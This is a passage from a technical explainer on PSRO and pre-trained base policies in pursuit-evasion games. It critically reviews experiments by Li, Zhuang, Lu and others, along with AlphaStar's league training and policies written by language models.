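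Pre-training therefore only needs to teach transferable skills, such as cutting off a fleeing evader, that make each best response faster to learn, even if the base policy isn't nearly optimal against every mixture. Experiments are needed to test whether it does so. The base policy also depends on the starting positions, exits and time limit, and *Grasper* warns that it may be a worse starting point than random parameters if any of these change.

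To use the method in another game, researchers would need a way to sample varied and meaningful opponents. Choosing random actions at every step usually isn't enough. Suppose an exit is six blocks away in a straight line on a grid, and the evader has only six steps and picks one of four directions at random for each. It would reach the exit in one game out of 4⁶ = 4,096. The pursuers would win nearly every game just by waiting for time to run out, and would learn little about catching someone who is trying to escape. Choosing an exit at random avoids this problem because every sampled evader heads for an exit.

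Poker has no equally simple list of goals. Learning to beat a player who bets and folds at random may teach habits that work badly against serious opponents. Researchers could instead sample opponents from a set of sensible playing styles or from policies saved during an earlier run, but the base policy would depend on how well those opponents covered the game. Both players would also probably need base policies, because neither could find a best response by comparing a few options.

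The game must also involve transferable skills, so a base policy would be no help in rock-paper-scissors.

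## How much does pre-training save, and can it mislead the search?

In the 2023 pursuit-evasion experiments, PSRO with a base policy beat PSRO from scratch in every game where Li and colleagues plotted both. The saving depends on the number of rounds and on how much training each response would otherwise need. Starting from the base policy may keep PSRO from finding policies very different from it, and Li and colleagues didn't test for this.

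### The 2023 experiments

Li and colleagues compared their method with PSRO from scratch and with NSGZero, an earlier program for these chases that combines neural networks with tree search. They ran every experiment with three random seeds on a workstation with one graphics card. The table lists the games and roughly how much running time the published plots cover.

| Map | Junctions | Pursuers | Time limit (steps) | Running time plotted |
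|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-by-20 grid | 400 | 2 | 10 | 1.4 hours |
| 10-by-10 grid | 100 | 4 | 6 | 2.8 hours |
| 20-by-20 grid | 400 | 4 | 11 | 5.6 hours |
| 50-by-50 grid | 2,500 | 4 | 26 | 6.9 hours |
| 100-by-100 grid | 10,000 | 8 | 51 | 22 hours |
| Singapore streets | 372 | 6 | 15 | 4.2 hours |

The experiments measured the pursuers' worst-case utility, their payoff when the evader picks its best exit. The pre-trained method started high and improved with fine-tuning. Close-up plots of its early results span payoffs of about 0.9 to 1.0 on the 10-by-10 and 20-by-20 grids, 0.8 to 1.0 on the 50-by-50 grid, and 0.8 to 0.9 in Singapore.

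On the largest grid, neither PSRO from scratch nor NSGZero reached a satisfactory result in the available time, so Li and colleagues plotted only their own method. The plot's payoff axis runs from 0.90 to 0.98 and its time axis from about 20,000 to 80,000 seconds. A payoff of 0.98 means that the evader escapes in 1% of games.

These running times appear to include pre-training. Li and colleagues don't say so directly, but they use a similar plot to conclude that one pre-training method takes longer than another, which they couldn't do if the times excluded pre-training. So the pre-trained method seems to have kept its lead even with pre-training time counted.

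On the 20-by-20 grid with two pursuers, where they had compared current positions with the full history, Li and colleagues also tested two other parts of the method:

- **Map embedding.** Without an embedding, PSRO never reached a high payoff. Standard LINE embeddings did better at first than the version with distances to exits, but the version with distances was more stable and seemed to finish higher.
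- **Pre-training method.** Meta-learning also produced a good base policy, but it seemed to improve less with fine-tuning than the one from multi-task learning.

None of these tests varied the amount of pre-training or fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of either is worthwhile.

### When does pre-training pay for itself?

Let P be the cost of pre-training, S the cost of training one response from scratch, and F the cost of fine-tuning one to the same quality. Over R rounds, training costs RS from scratch and P + RF with a base policy. Pre-training therefore pays when

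P < R(S − F).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that pre-training takes 60 million steps, training a response from scratch takes 10 million, and fine-tuning takes 2 million. Each round then saves 8 million steps, so the pre-trained method has used fewer steps in total from the eighth round on. It has used 70 million steps instead of 50 million after 5 rounds, and 100 million instead of 200 million after 20.

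The settings Zhuang and colleagues published for their 7-by-7 grid give a more realistic case. Pre-training takes 24,000 games, so over 20 rounds it has to save at least 1,200 games per round to make up for them. Fine-tuning takes 5,040 games per response, so pre-training reduces the total number of games if an equally good response from scratch would need more than 6,240. Zhuang and colleagues did not test PSRO from scratch, so we can't tell from their results whether a response would need that many.

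Much longer pre-training can be justified when the base policy serves many games. In *Grasper*, Li and colleagues divide the pre-training time among 1,000 training games before they compare running times. The first 2 million of their 20 million pre-training episodes took 9,955 seconds. At that speed, all 20 million would take about 28 hours, or 100 seconds per game. Someone who needs to solve only one chase would have to count the full 28 hours, whereas *Grasper* puts the time that the 2023 method needs for a 10-by-10 grid at one to two hours.

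The break-even rule assumes that both versions of PSRO need the same number of rounds. If fine-tuned responses are weaker or too similar, PSRO may need more rounds. In the invented example, 200 million training steps would cover 20 rounds from scratch or 70 rounds with a base policy. But the payoff table would grow from 21² = 441 entries to 71² = 5,041. At 1,000 games per entry and 50 steps per game, filling the larger table would take 252 million steps, more than the 200 million used for training. If a simulated step takes as much compute as a training step, the pre-trained version can run for at most 39 rounds before it uses more compute in total than 20 rounds from scratch.

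### What the comparison leaves out

A common practice that needs no pre-training is to start each response from the previous round's policy. Lian also tested this, but neither baseline in the 2023 paper does it, so we can't tell how much of the benefit requires a base policy and how much would come from any warm start. The paper's main text also doesn't specify whether PSRO from scratch received the same map embeddings. If it didn't, the embeddings may account for part of the difference.

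The high starting payoffs suggest that these games mostly tested learning to catch the evader, with little need for a balanced mixture of policies. Zhuang and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper, test mixing better. On two small grids where the pursuers' equilibrium chance of a capture is 50%, the pre-trained method reached 48.6% and 49.3%.

Its results on street maps varied much more. The table shows the pursuers' win rate against the evader's best exit:

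| Map | Junctions | PSRO with a base policy | Grasper | NSGZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney Opera House | 65 | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Mumbai | 71 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| Singapore | 158 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard | 200 | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Times Square | 242 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manhattan | 620 | 13% | 59% | 1% |

On the Scotland Yard map, both other methods won almost every game, so PSRO with a base policy clearly missed a much better solution. Pre-training in general can't be the cause, because Grasper also uses it. The cause might be the particular base policy or other parts of the training. The Times Square result is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether the pursuers can win there.

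All these worst-case figures also assume that the evader chooses only an exit, not the route to it. Zhuang and colleagues call the measure "pseudo worst-case utility" because it averages over several sampled routes to each exit, whereas the true worst case would consider every route separately. Suppose the program picks one of ten routes to the north exit at random, and the pursuers always catch the evader on nine of them but never on the tenth. The measured capture rate for that exit is 90%, but an evader who always took the tenth route would always escape.

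In the 2023 grids, the time limit is about half the width of the map. If the evader starts near the middle, it has little time for detours, so restricting it to a choice of exit may not matter much. Longer chases can be very different. Zhuang and colleagues trained pursuers for a four-step game on a 7-by-7 grid, and the pursuers won 99.6% of the time against an evader choosing the best exit. Doubling the time limit without retraining the pursuers reduced their win rate to 7.7%.

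Zhuang and colleagues also tested an evader that chooses each move separately. On the Mumbai map, the pre-trained pursuers caught it in 94% of 1,000 games. But the evader had trained alongside other pursuers, so it hadn't learned to exploit the ones it faced.

Li and colleagues claim more about scale than their experiments show. According to the abstract of the published version, their method can solve games on city maps with "tens of thousands of crossroads", but their largest map is an artificial grid with 10,000 junctions, and their only real street map has 372. Zhuang and colleagues tried a 100-by-100 grid with a limit of 200 steps instead of 51, and none of the methods had finished training after several days. Their programs list every possible route that visits no junction twice, and even on a 30-by-30 grid this step hadn't finished after two days.

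### Can a warm start hide better responses?

A reinforcement learner learns only from the actions it tries. A trained policy gives most actions a very low probability, so it may rarely try an unusual plan. Lian argues that policies inherited from earlier rounds restrict exploration in this way because they still favor actions that worked against previous opponents.

Suppose the best response requires three unusual moves in a row, and the base policy makes each with probability 0.01. It would make all three in one game out of a million, so the sequence would almost certainly not appear in 5,040 games of fine-tuning. A random policy with four equally likely moves at each step would make all three in one game out of 64, or about 79 times in 5,040 games. The random policy has this advantage only if it reaches the situation where the sequence starts. If getting there takes skill, the base policy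 may find the sequence sooner.

The *GraphChase* settings add a small reward for randomness during training, which makes a policy less likely to stop trying an action completely. But the same base policy still shapes every response. If it never learned to send the whole team to one exit, for example, all its fine-tuned copies may keep spreading the team out, and the population would grow without gaining the policy that PSRO needs.

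When fine-tuning fails to find an improvement, the search can appear to have converged, because the policy started close to the current payoff and stayed there. A learner that starts from scratch often fails more obviously, by losing most of its games. Repeating the fine-tuning run may not help, because if the base policy makes the improvement almost impossible to find, every run is likely to fail for the same reason.

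In the 2023 method, this can affect only the pursuers' side of the search. The program evaluates every exit directly, so it still detects exits that the pursuers guard badly, but it has no similar check for a pursuer policy that would do much better against the evader's mixture. It may therefore estimate the pursuers' worst case over exits accurately and still miss a much better strategy for them. On the small grids, where the value is known to be 50%, the pursuers could have gained at most about 1.4 percentage points, so the warm start did little harm there.

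### Loss of plasticity

Earlier training can also make a network learn less well, even when it does try the right actions. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) studied this effect in image classification. They trained one network on half the images in a dataset, then on all of them. They trained another from random parameters on all the images from the start. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the first, warm-started network did worse on new ones. With one standard training method, its accuracy was 74.4% instead of 78.0% on CIFAR-10, and 35.0% instead of 41.4% on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, an easier dataset of house numbers, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

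Some training settings closed the gap, but then the warm-started network took about as long to train as a new one. Ash and Adams found a better remedy, which is to shrink the old parameters towards zero and add a little random noise:

θ ← λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

Their result doesn't transfer directly to PSRO because they measured accuracy on new images, while a PSRO response trains and plays in the same game against the same mixture of opponent policies. For PSRO, the more relevant problem is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data.

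*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found this decline in on-policy methods, which learn only from games played by the current policy. PPO, the algorithm Li and colleagues use, is one of them. Some remedies that work in other kinds of learning failed in these methods. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, by Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), links the problem in PPO to how random the policy's actions are. They studied continuous actions, such as robot movements, so the link may be different in a game with a few possible moves.

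The closest evidence on pre-training comes from Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*. They pre-trained policies for a simulated maze on a fixed dataset, then let them continue learning by acting in the maze. Pre-training lasted 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 2 million updates, with 20 random seeds. The policies had similar scores when pre-training ended, but those pre-trained for longer improved less afterwards. Those pre-trained for 1 or 2 million updates hardly improved at all.

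More pre-training had also reduced the share of active units in the network. The inactive units may have caused the problem, but longer training may also have made the policies' behaviour harder to change. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a new network to imitate the pre-trained policy, while temporarily freezing some of the new network's units at their random starting values. Across 16 tasks, this raised the total score after further learning by 35% with one algorithm and 20% with another, although it lowered the score on a few tasks. Because the new network starts further learning with roughly the same behaviour as the pre-trained policy, the improvement suggests that the condition of the network itself affects later learning.

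Their base policies learned from fixed data, whereas Li and colleagues' base policy keeps playing new games against varied evaders. Loss of plasticity may therefore be milder in PSRO, but nobody appears to have measured it there. The results still suggest stopping pre-training soon after the base policy's score levels off, because further training takes time and may make fine-tuning less effective.

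The learning rate may matter too. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that one reason for loss of plasticity is that parameters grow during training, so updates of the same size change them by a smaller proportion. It also reports that raising the learning rate can restore much of the lost plasticity. Li and colleagues instead lower the rate for fine-tuning, which could make a large change of strategy harder to learn.

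Loss of plasticity is also hard to diagnose. *AltNet* (2025) notes that its exact cause is unknown, so researchers usually infer the loss from poor performance, which can have other causes. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots with different amounts of random noise. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but unstable estimates of future reward were the main cause of failure in the hardest noisy conditions. A PSRO response that fails to improve against a random mixture of opponents may have a similar problem.

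### Reducing the bias and checking the result

Starting each round's response from the base policy limits how much training a network accumulates. With the *GraphChase* settings, each response has trained on about 29,000 games in total, compared with about 125,000 by round 20 if each response continued from the last one. However, returning to the base policy can't repair damage from pre-training, and it gives every response the same initial behavior.

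Users could therefore train some responses from random parameters. In the earlier invented example, doing this every fifth round would raise the total for 20 rounds from 100 million steps to 132 million, still well below the 200 million needed to train every response from scratch. If the responses trained from scratch repeatedly did better than the fine-tuned ones, that would suggest the base policy was keeping PSRO from finding stronger responses.

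The most direct check is to fix both players' final mixtures after PSRO has finished and train new best responses against them, independently of the base policy. In the pursuit game, a new team of pursuers trains against the evader's mixture, and a new evader that can choose any move trains against the pursuers' mixture. If either earns more than its side's final mixture does against the same opponent, PSRO has missed an improvement.

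Timbers et al. and Bighashdel et al. used checks of this kind in other games, and *R2PS* (2025) used one in pursuit games. It trained an evader for 30,000 games directly against the R2PS pursuers, who still won more than half the time on half of the test maps. The paper didn't report the same check for the PSRO pursuers in its comparison. Those pursuers had trained on the test maps, but they struggled on most of them against one of the strong evaders that both methods faced.

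An audit gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the new responses may also fail to learn, as those that started from random parameters did in running-with-scissors. An auditor should therefore try both random and pre-trained starting points and keep the response with the highest payoff. The auditor should then estimate that response's payoff again on new test games, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

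## Can the starting policy come from outside the game being solved?

The 2023 method pre-trains its base policy on the same chase that PSRO then solves, so every new chase needs new pre-training. Researchers have therefore looked for starting policies that can be used in many games. Some train one system on many chases, some imitate human players, and some have a language model write each policy as a program.

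### Many chases on one map

In *Grasper*, Li and colleagues train one system on chases that share a map but have different exits, starting positions and time limits. Given a new chase, the system produces a base policy for it.

Reusing a base policy from a different chase can be worse than starting from a random policy. Suppose the pursuers trained with all the exits in the north, and the exits are now in the south. They will head north almost every time, so fine-tuning will provide few examples of southward moves, whereas a random policy would try both directions. Li and colleagues give this risk as a reason for their design, but their main experiments don't measure it.

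Grasper first describes the chase in numbers. Each junction gets a short list that records whether it is an exit, whether the evader starts there, how many pursuers start there, and how many streets meet there. An exit with two pursuers and three streets would be (1, 0, 2, 3). A graph neural network, which updates each junction's numbers using those of its neighbours, processes these lists, and the program combines the results into one list, g. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network, then turns g and the time limit T into the parameters θ of the pursuers' policy:

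θ = H(g, T).

A simpler design gives g and T as extra inputs to a single policy network used for all chases. Li and colleagues tested this, and it did about as well as a network without those inputs. The hypernetwork, which gives each chase its own parameters, did much better.

Training has three stages:

1. **Learning to describe chases.** The program hides some of the junctions' numbers and trains the graph network to fill them in from the rest of the map. The graph network then stays fixed.
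2. **Pre-training the hypernetwork.** The program draws several chases and several random evaders for each. It generates a policy for each chase, plays the games, and updates the hypernetwork with MAPPO.
3. **Fine-tuning.** PSRO solves the user's chase as in the 2023 method, with the generated policy as its base policy.

With the graph network trained separately, the first two stages took 2.8 hours for the first 2 million pre-training games, compared with 11.1 hours when both networks trained together.

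### Guiding pursuers along shortest paths

The second stage also draws the pursuers towards a reference policy, π̂, which follows shortest paths based on the evader's chosen exit. The training loss is

L = L(MAPPO) + α KL(π ‖ π̂),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the guidance. As written, the divergence is infinite unless π always makes the reference move, because π̂ gives every other move zero probability. The reverse divergence is −log π(a\*), where a\* is the reference move. This is finite whenever π gives that move some probability, so the program may use this version.

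The reference policy knows the evader's exit, but the pursuers don't. Suppose that, given what the pursuers have seen, the evader is going north with probability 0.6 and south with 0.4, and that the reference move a\* matches the exit. The average of −log π(a\*) is smallest when a pursuer goes north 60% of the time and south 40%. Waiting at a junction between the two exits might be better, but the pursuer can only learn this from the rewards.

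### How well did Grasper do?

Li and colleagues used five pursuers, eight exits and time limits of 6 to 10 steps. They tested on a 10-by-10 grid, a map of Singapore, the board of the game Scotland Yard, and an artificial network in which a few junctions have many streets. Pre-training used 1,000 chases and 20 million games. Each PSRO response then trained for only ten games, or at most 500 pursuer moves (10 games × 10 steps × 5 pursuers).

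On all four maps, Grasper started and finished with a higher payoff than an adapted version of the 2023 method, which used the same shortest-path guidance. It also beat PSRO from scratch, but 500 moves are far too few to train a network from random parameters, so this result is weak evidence of how PSRO from scratch would do with a normal amount of training.

The next table shows the pursuers' payoffs on the grid after Li and colleagues removed parts of the system. The position layer, a trained part of the policy, turns locations, pursuer numbers and time steps into more useful inputs.

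| Version | Chases from the training set | New chases |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| No shortest-path guidance | −0.05 | −0.64 |
| No position layer | −0.54 | −0.60 |
| Neither | −0.52 | −0.63 |

In the new chases, the evader escaped in 27.5% of games against the full system and in 82% against the version without the guidance. Experience from other chases was therefore not enough without a hand-designed source of good moves.

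Li and colleagues chose the test chases by Grasper's own score before fine-tuning. They used 30 chases from the training set in which the base policy scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and 30 new ones in which it scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This excluded chases that were too easy or too hard, but it also fixed Grasper's starting score in advance. The results therefore don't measure how well Grasper would do in a randomly chosen new chase. We also can't attribute the whole gap between 0.90 and 0.45 to unfamiliarity, because the new chases were chosen to be ones where Grasper started badly. Zhuang and colleagues' tests, in which Grasper beat the 2023 method on five of six street maps, are better evidence of an advantage.

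The "worst-case utility" is also more lenient than its name suggests. *Grasper* defines it as the pursuers' average payoff against the evader's final meta-strategy, whereas the 2023 paper used the evader's best exit. The evader's responses in *Grasper* follow a softmax rule, which with eight exits can't give any exit a probability above about 51%. If the pursuers guarded seven exits perfectly and left one open, this evader would escape about half the time, and the pursuers' payoff would be about −0.03. An evader who always chose the open exit would reduce it to −1.

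### Policies for maps outside the training set

Li and colleagues left generalisation to different kinds of map for future work. *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy on many maps, then uses it on new ones without fine-tuning or PSRO.

Their network receives each junction's shortest distance to every player and every exit, rather than an identifying number. These distances have the same meaning on any map, and if a road closes during a chase, the program only has to recompute them.

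The training set contains 152 street networks made from 76 computer-generated maps. On each one, the pursuers train against a strong evader that the program calculates in advance. In the version without exits, the pursuers win when half of them are next to the evader at the same time. Let D(s) be the number of steps the pursuers need from position s if both sides play as well as possible. D is zero where the pursuers have already won, and the program works backwards from there using

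D(s) = 1 + min over the pursuers' moves of [max over the evader's moves of D(next position)].

For example, suppose one pursuer chases an evader along a street with junctions 1 to 5. If the pursuer is at 3 and the evader at 5, the pursuer moves to 4 and wins, so D = 1. If the pursuer is at 2 and the evader at 4, the pursuer moves to 3 and the evader can do no better than run to 5, so D = 2. The calculated players choose the moves that achieve these values. If the game has an equilibrium without randomisation, their policies form one.

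With exits, this calculation no longer works, so Lu and colleagues use a rule of thumb. A pursuer can guard an exit if it can get there no later than the evader. The program orders the guardable exits from nearest to farthest from the evader and finds the largest k for which a different pursuer can guard each of the first k. It then sends those pursuers to those exits. The evader heads for the nearest exit that no pursuer can guard, if there is one.

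During training, the network learns from rewards and from a term −β log π(a\*), where a\* is the move calculated for the pursuers. Training was slower without the calculated moves. Without the rewards, the network only imitated those moves and performed worse on new maps.

For small teams on unchanging maps, users could just run the calculation, which takes about ten seconds for two pursuers and 500 junctions. But the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of pursuers, and every change to the map requires a new calculation. In *R2PS*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, the calculation took 33 to 139 seconds on maps with about 1,250 to 2,070 junctions, while the trained network chose a move in about a hundredth of a second.

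### How well does a policy transfer without fine-tuning?

Lu and colleagues tested the network on ten maps that were not used to train it, in games with two pursuers and no exits. Against the calculated evader, the network succeeded in 60% to 100% of games, depending on the map, and in 85% on average. Pursuers that took the shortest path to the evader succeeded in 27%, while the calculated pursuers always succeeded.

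The network sometimes did better than the calculated pursuers it had learned from. On a map where two pursuers can't guarantee a capture, it caught the calculated evader in 44% of games, compared with 10% for the calculated pursuers. The calculated pursuers never randomise, and their moves are proven optimal only where capture is guaranteed.

For games with exits, Lu and colleagues used Grasper's rules, with five pursuers and eight exits. Without fine-tuning, their policy scored 0.637 on the grid and 0.652 on the Scotland Yard map, so the evader escaped in about 18% of games. They report that Grasper's published results after ten minutes of PSRO matched their policy's only on the Scotland Yard map.

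This comparison is weak because the two policies were tested on different chases. Lu and colleagues could not reproduce Grasper's selection of chases, so they generated 1,000 with their own rules. They required that for every exit the evader could reach in time, at least one pursuer was as close or closer. Grasper was tested on new chases where it scored between 0.1 and 0.2 before fine-tuning, so its low starting score resulted from the selection. To learn which policy transfers better, researchers would have to run both on the same chases.

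Training also takes a long time. For five pursuers and eight exits, 1,000 training games took 159 minutes on two A100 graphics processors, so the full 30,000 would take about 80 hours. That much training is worthwhile only if users need to solve many chases or need an answer immediately.

*R2PS* makes the game harder by letting pursuers see only junctions within two steps. The program tracks where the evader could be and passes this to the network. The network trained for 100,000 games on 300 maps, then played on ten new ones. The researchers compared it with PSRO, which trained directly on the test maps for ten rounds of 10,000 games.

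The table shows the pursuers' success rates on six of the maps. The calculated evader sees everything, including the pursuers' next moves, and the trained evader learned specifically to beat the *R2PS* pursuers.

| Map | R2PS against calculated evader | PSRO against calculated evader | R2PS against trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Scotland Yard | 76% | 0% | 73% |
| Times Square | 95% | 4% | 27% |
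| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 38% | 0% | 10% |
| Eiffel Tower | 100% | 52% | 55% |
| Sydney Opera House | 95% | 11% | 31% |

The network beat PSRO on all ten maps, even though PSRO had trained on them. But this version of PSRO had no base policy and apparently no calculated moves to learn from, so the result doesn't show that transfer works better than pre-training followed by PSRO.

The results at Times Square show a more basic problem. The pursuers caught the calculated evader in 95% of games but the trained one in only 27%. Lu and colleagues rightly argue that a robust policy must do well against an equilibrium opponent, so training against one removes weak policies. But a policy can do well against that opponent and still be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock earns zero on average against the equilibrium mixture, as every policy does, but it always loses to paper.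 *R2PS* uses the calculated pursuers' moves partly to avoid such solutions. However, the calculated evader is optimal only against pursuers who can see everything, so it doesn't try to exploit the limited view of the pursuers in *R2PS*. The trained evader could learn to do this.

PSRO could correct this kind of problem because it adds opponents whenever it finds a weakness, but none of these papers tests a policy trained on many maps as the base policy for PSRO on a new map. Lu and colleagues suggest the reverse, using PSRO to produce the training opponents in games where nobody can calculate them.

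### Human games: AlphaStar

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Nobody can calculate good opponents for a game this large, but people have played it millions of times. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used human games to train AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the game's highest league and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

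AlphaStar's starting policy for reinforcement learning came from imitating people. A network learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then trained further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, this policy was rated above 84% of ranked players.

Human data solved an exploration problem. Suppose a policy has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft but can't use them well, it will lose more often, so reinforcement learning will make it less likely to build them again. It would have to make thousands of suitable moves by chance before aircraft became worthwhile. A policy trained to imitate people can already build and use them.

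Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in a simpler setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. Their ratings use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means about ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
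| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning that used the imitation policy only as a starting point gained 84 points over imitation alone, equivalent to winning about 62% of games against it. Applying the penalty throughout training added another 380 points, equivalent to winning about 90% of games against the version without the penalty.

In StarCraft, a good starting point helped much more when something kept the policy from forgetting what it had learned. The 2023 pursuit method relies on a low learning rate to prevent such forgetting. A penalty might help there too, but it would make responses very different from the base policy harder to learn, and a warm start already risks missing them. Chases of ten steps may also need less protection against forgetting than StarCraft games with thousands of decisions.

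### Resetting agents to the human policy

AlphaStar's training resembled PSRO with a base policy. It used a league, a growing collection of fixed policies and the agents still training against them. The league had three kinds of agent, which Vinyals and colleagues trained at the same time:

- **Main agents** trained against themselves and past members of the league, and never restarted.
- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program added a copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy.
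- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the whole league. Each time the program saved a copy of one, there was a 25% chance that it would also reset the agent to the imitation policy.

A reset main exploiter works much like a new pursuer response in the 2023 method. Each starts from its own pre-trained policy every time and trains against particular opponents. Resetting also encourages variety, because an exploiter doesn't have to build on the last weakness it found. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller-scale reimplementation, infers that AlphaStar's exploiters could catch up with the main agents within a single training period, even though the main agents never reset.

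Opponents came from a rule called prioritised fictitious self-play. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the program selects B with probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ,

where a larger p puts more weight on the hardest opponents. Suppose A beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so A plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games.

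A Nash meta-solver may give zero probability to a policy the learner can't beat, whereas league training gives some weight to every opponent that still beats the agent. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) likewise describes the main agent's goal as beating the whole population.

A PSRO policy also stops changing once it joins the population, whereas AlphaStar's main agents kept training for the whole 44-day run, which produced almost 900 fixed policies. PSRO returns a mixture of policies, but AlphaStar used a single main agent for each race in its matches against people. Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium over the league only to analyse its progress. This equilibrium gave little weight to old policies, which suggests that training wasn't cycling through the same strategies.

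In the simpler setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. These tests removed the exploiters completely, so they don't show whether resetting them worked better than letting them continue training.

Few others have the computing power to repeat this. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips. For *TStarBot-X*, a single exploiter period of the original length took more than ten days. The approach also needs a large collection of human games, which is unlikely to exist for a police chase through a particular city.

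### Language models that write policies

A language model learns about many games from its training data. *Code-Space Response Oracles* uses this knowledge by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each best response as a program. The rest of the loop is ordinary PSRO.

The model's parameters never change, so there is no fine-tuning. Instead, the prompt contains the rules and information about the opponents, either their source code or a summary of how they play. The researchers tested three ways of producing a response:

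- **One attempt.** The model writes a program, which joins the population without any revision.
- **Repeated revision.** If the program loses to the opponents' mixture, the model sees the result and tries again, up to ten times.
- **Evolution.** AlphaEvolve, the program-evolving system that other researchers used to search for new meta-solvers, generates many variants and favours those with the highest payoffs.

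Repeated revision stops as soon as a program at least breaks even against the current mixture. The mixture already breaks even against itself, so the accepted program may be no improvement. Evolution keeps looking for higher payoffs, so it is closer to a best-response search.

The first test was rock-paper-scissors repeated 1,000 times, so players could look for patterns in each other's choices. After 20 rounds of training, the researchers played the final mixture against 43 programs from past competitions. The table shows the mixture's net wins per match, averaged over all opponents, and its loss to the opponent it did worst against. The score in the last column is the first figure minus the second.

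| Method | Average win | Worst loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with opponents described in words | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Evolution | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
| Gemma 3 language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Contextual regret minimisation | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |

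All three versions did much better than PSRO with neural networks, but those networks did worse than random play, which would break even on average against every opponent. Contextual regret minimisation, which learns by self-play without a language model, had a higher average win and a smaller worst loss than any of the three versions in the table.

The program-writing method requires fewer language-model calls than having a model choose every move. Gemma needs 1,000 calls to play one match that way. With repeated revision, the program-writing method has the model write at most 11 programs per round, or 220 over 20 rounds, and the finished programs can play any number of matches without further calls.

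Information about the opponents was essential. When the prompt left it out, a single attempt still won by an average of 135.3, because the model's general knowledge was enough to beat many simple programs, but it lost to one opponent by 614.2. Summaries of the opponents worked better than source code with one attempt, but worse with repeated revision.

Showing the model the five opponents with the highest probabilities generally helped, even if some of those probabilities were close to zero. The equilibrium often put most of its weight on the newest program, and a response to that program alone could be too specialised. Lanctot and colleagues raised a similar concern about Nash mixtures when they introduced PSRO.

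### Poker, and what the scores leave out

The second game was 100 hands of Leduc poker. The test opponents were a player that always calls, a player that folds whenever it can, and a nearly optimal single-hand strategy computed with CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. The figures are winnings and losses per match.

| Method | Average win | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
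| Repeated revision | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| Evolution | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 |

More searching improved results on both measures. Evolution won more on average than CFR+ because its programs adapted to weak opponents. Against the player who always calls, evolution won 110.3 per match, while CFR+ won 62.1.

The code shows how one of these programs adapts. It estimates the probability f that the opponent will fold to a raise, then calculates the value of raising roughly as

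f × (current pot) + (1 − f) × (expected result if the opponent calls).

Against someone who always folds, f approaches 1, so the program raises with any hand. If the opponent always calls, f approaches 0 and the program raises only with strong hands. A neural network could learn the same behaviour, but the rule would be much harder to read from its parameters.

The researchers call the worst loss a form of exploitability, but they measured it against only the three test opponents. The largest losses came against CFR+, which plays its equilibrium strategy and doesn't try to exploit its opponent. A policy can do well against an equilibrium strategy and still be easy to beat, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Measuring how exploitable the programs are would require training an opponent specifically against them.

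The model may also have already seen strategies for these games. The researchers accept this for rock-paper-scissors, but argue that the model still had to respond to new mixtures of programs. Leaving out the opponents' information had a large effect, which supports this argument. Still, the results may not carry over to an unfamiliar game, where the model would start with less knowledge.

Larger games are also a problem because the rules, the observations and the opponents' code must all fit into the prompt. The researchers leave open whether the method could work in Stratego or StarCraft. Language models have improved a great deal since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they can now run their own experiments. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), each agent has two hours to write policies, test them and revise the code, again with the model's parameters fixed. The agents aim to work well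 with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games, including the card game Hanabi. A similar agent could serve as PSRO's response oracle by testing its policies against the current opponent mixture.

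## Does PSRO beat simpler ways of learning to play?

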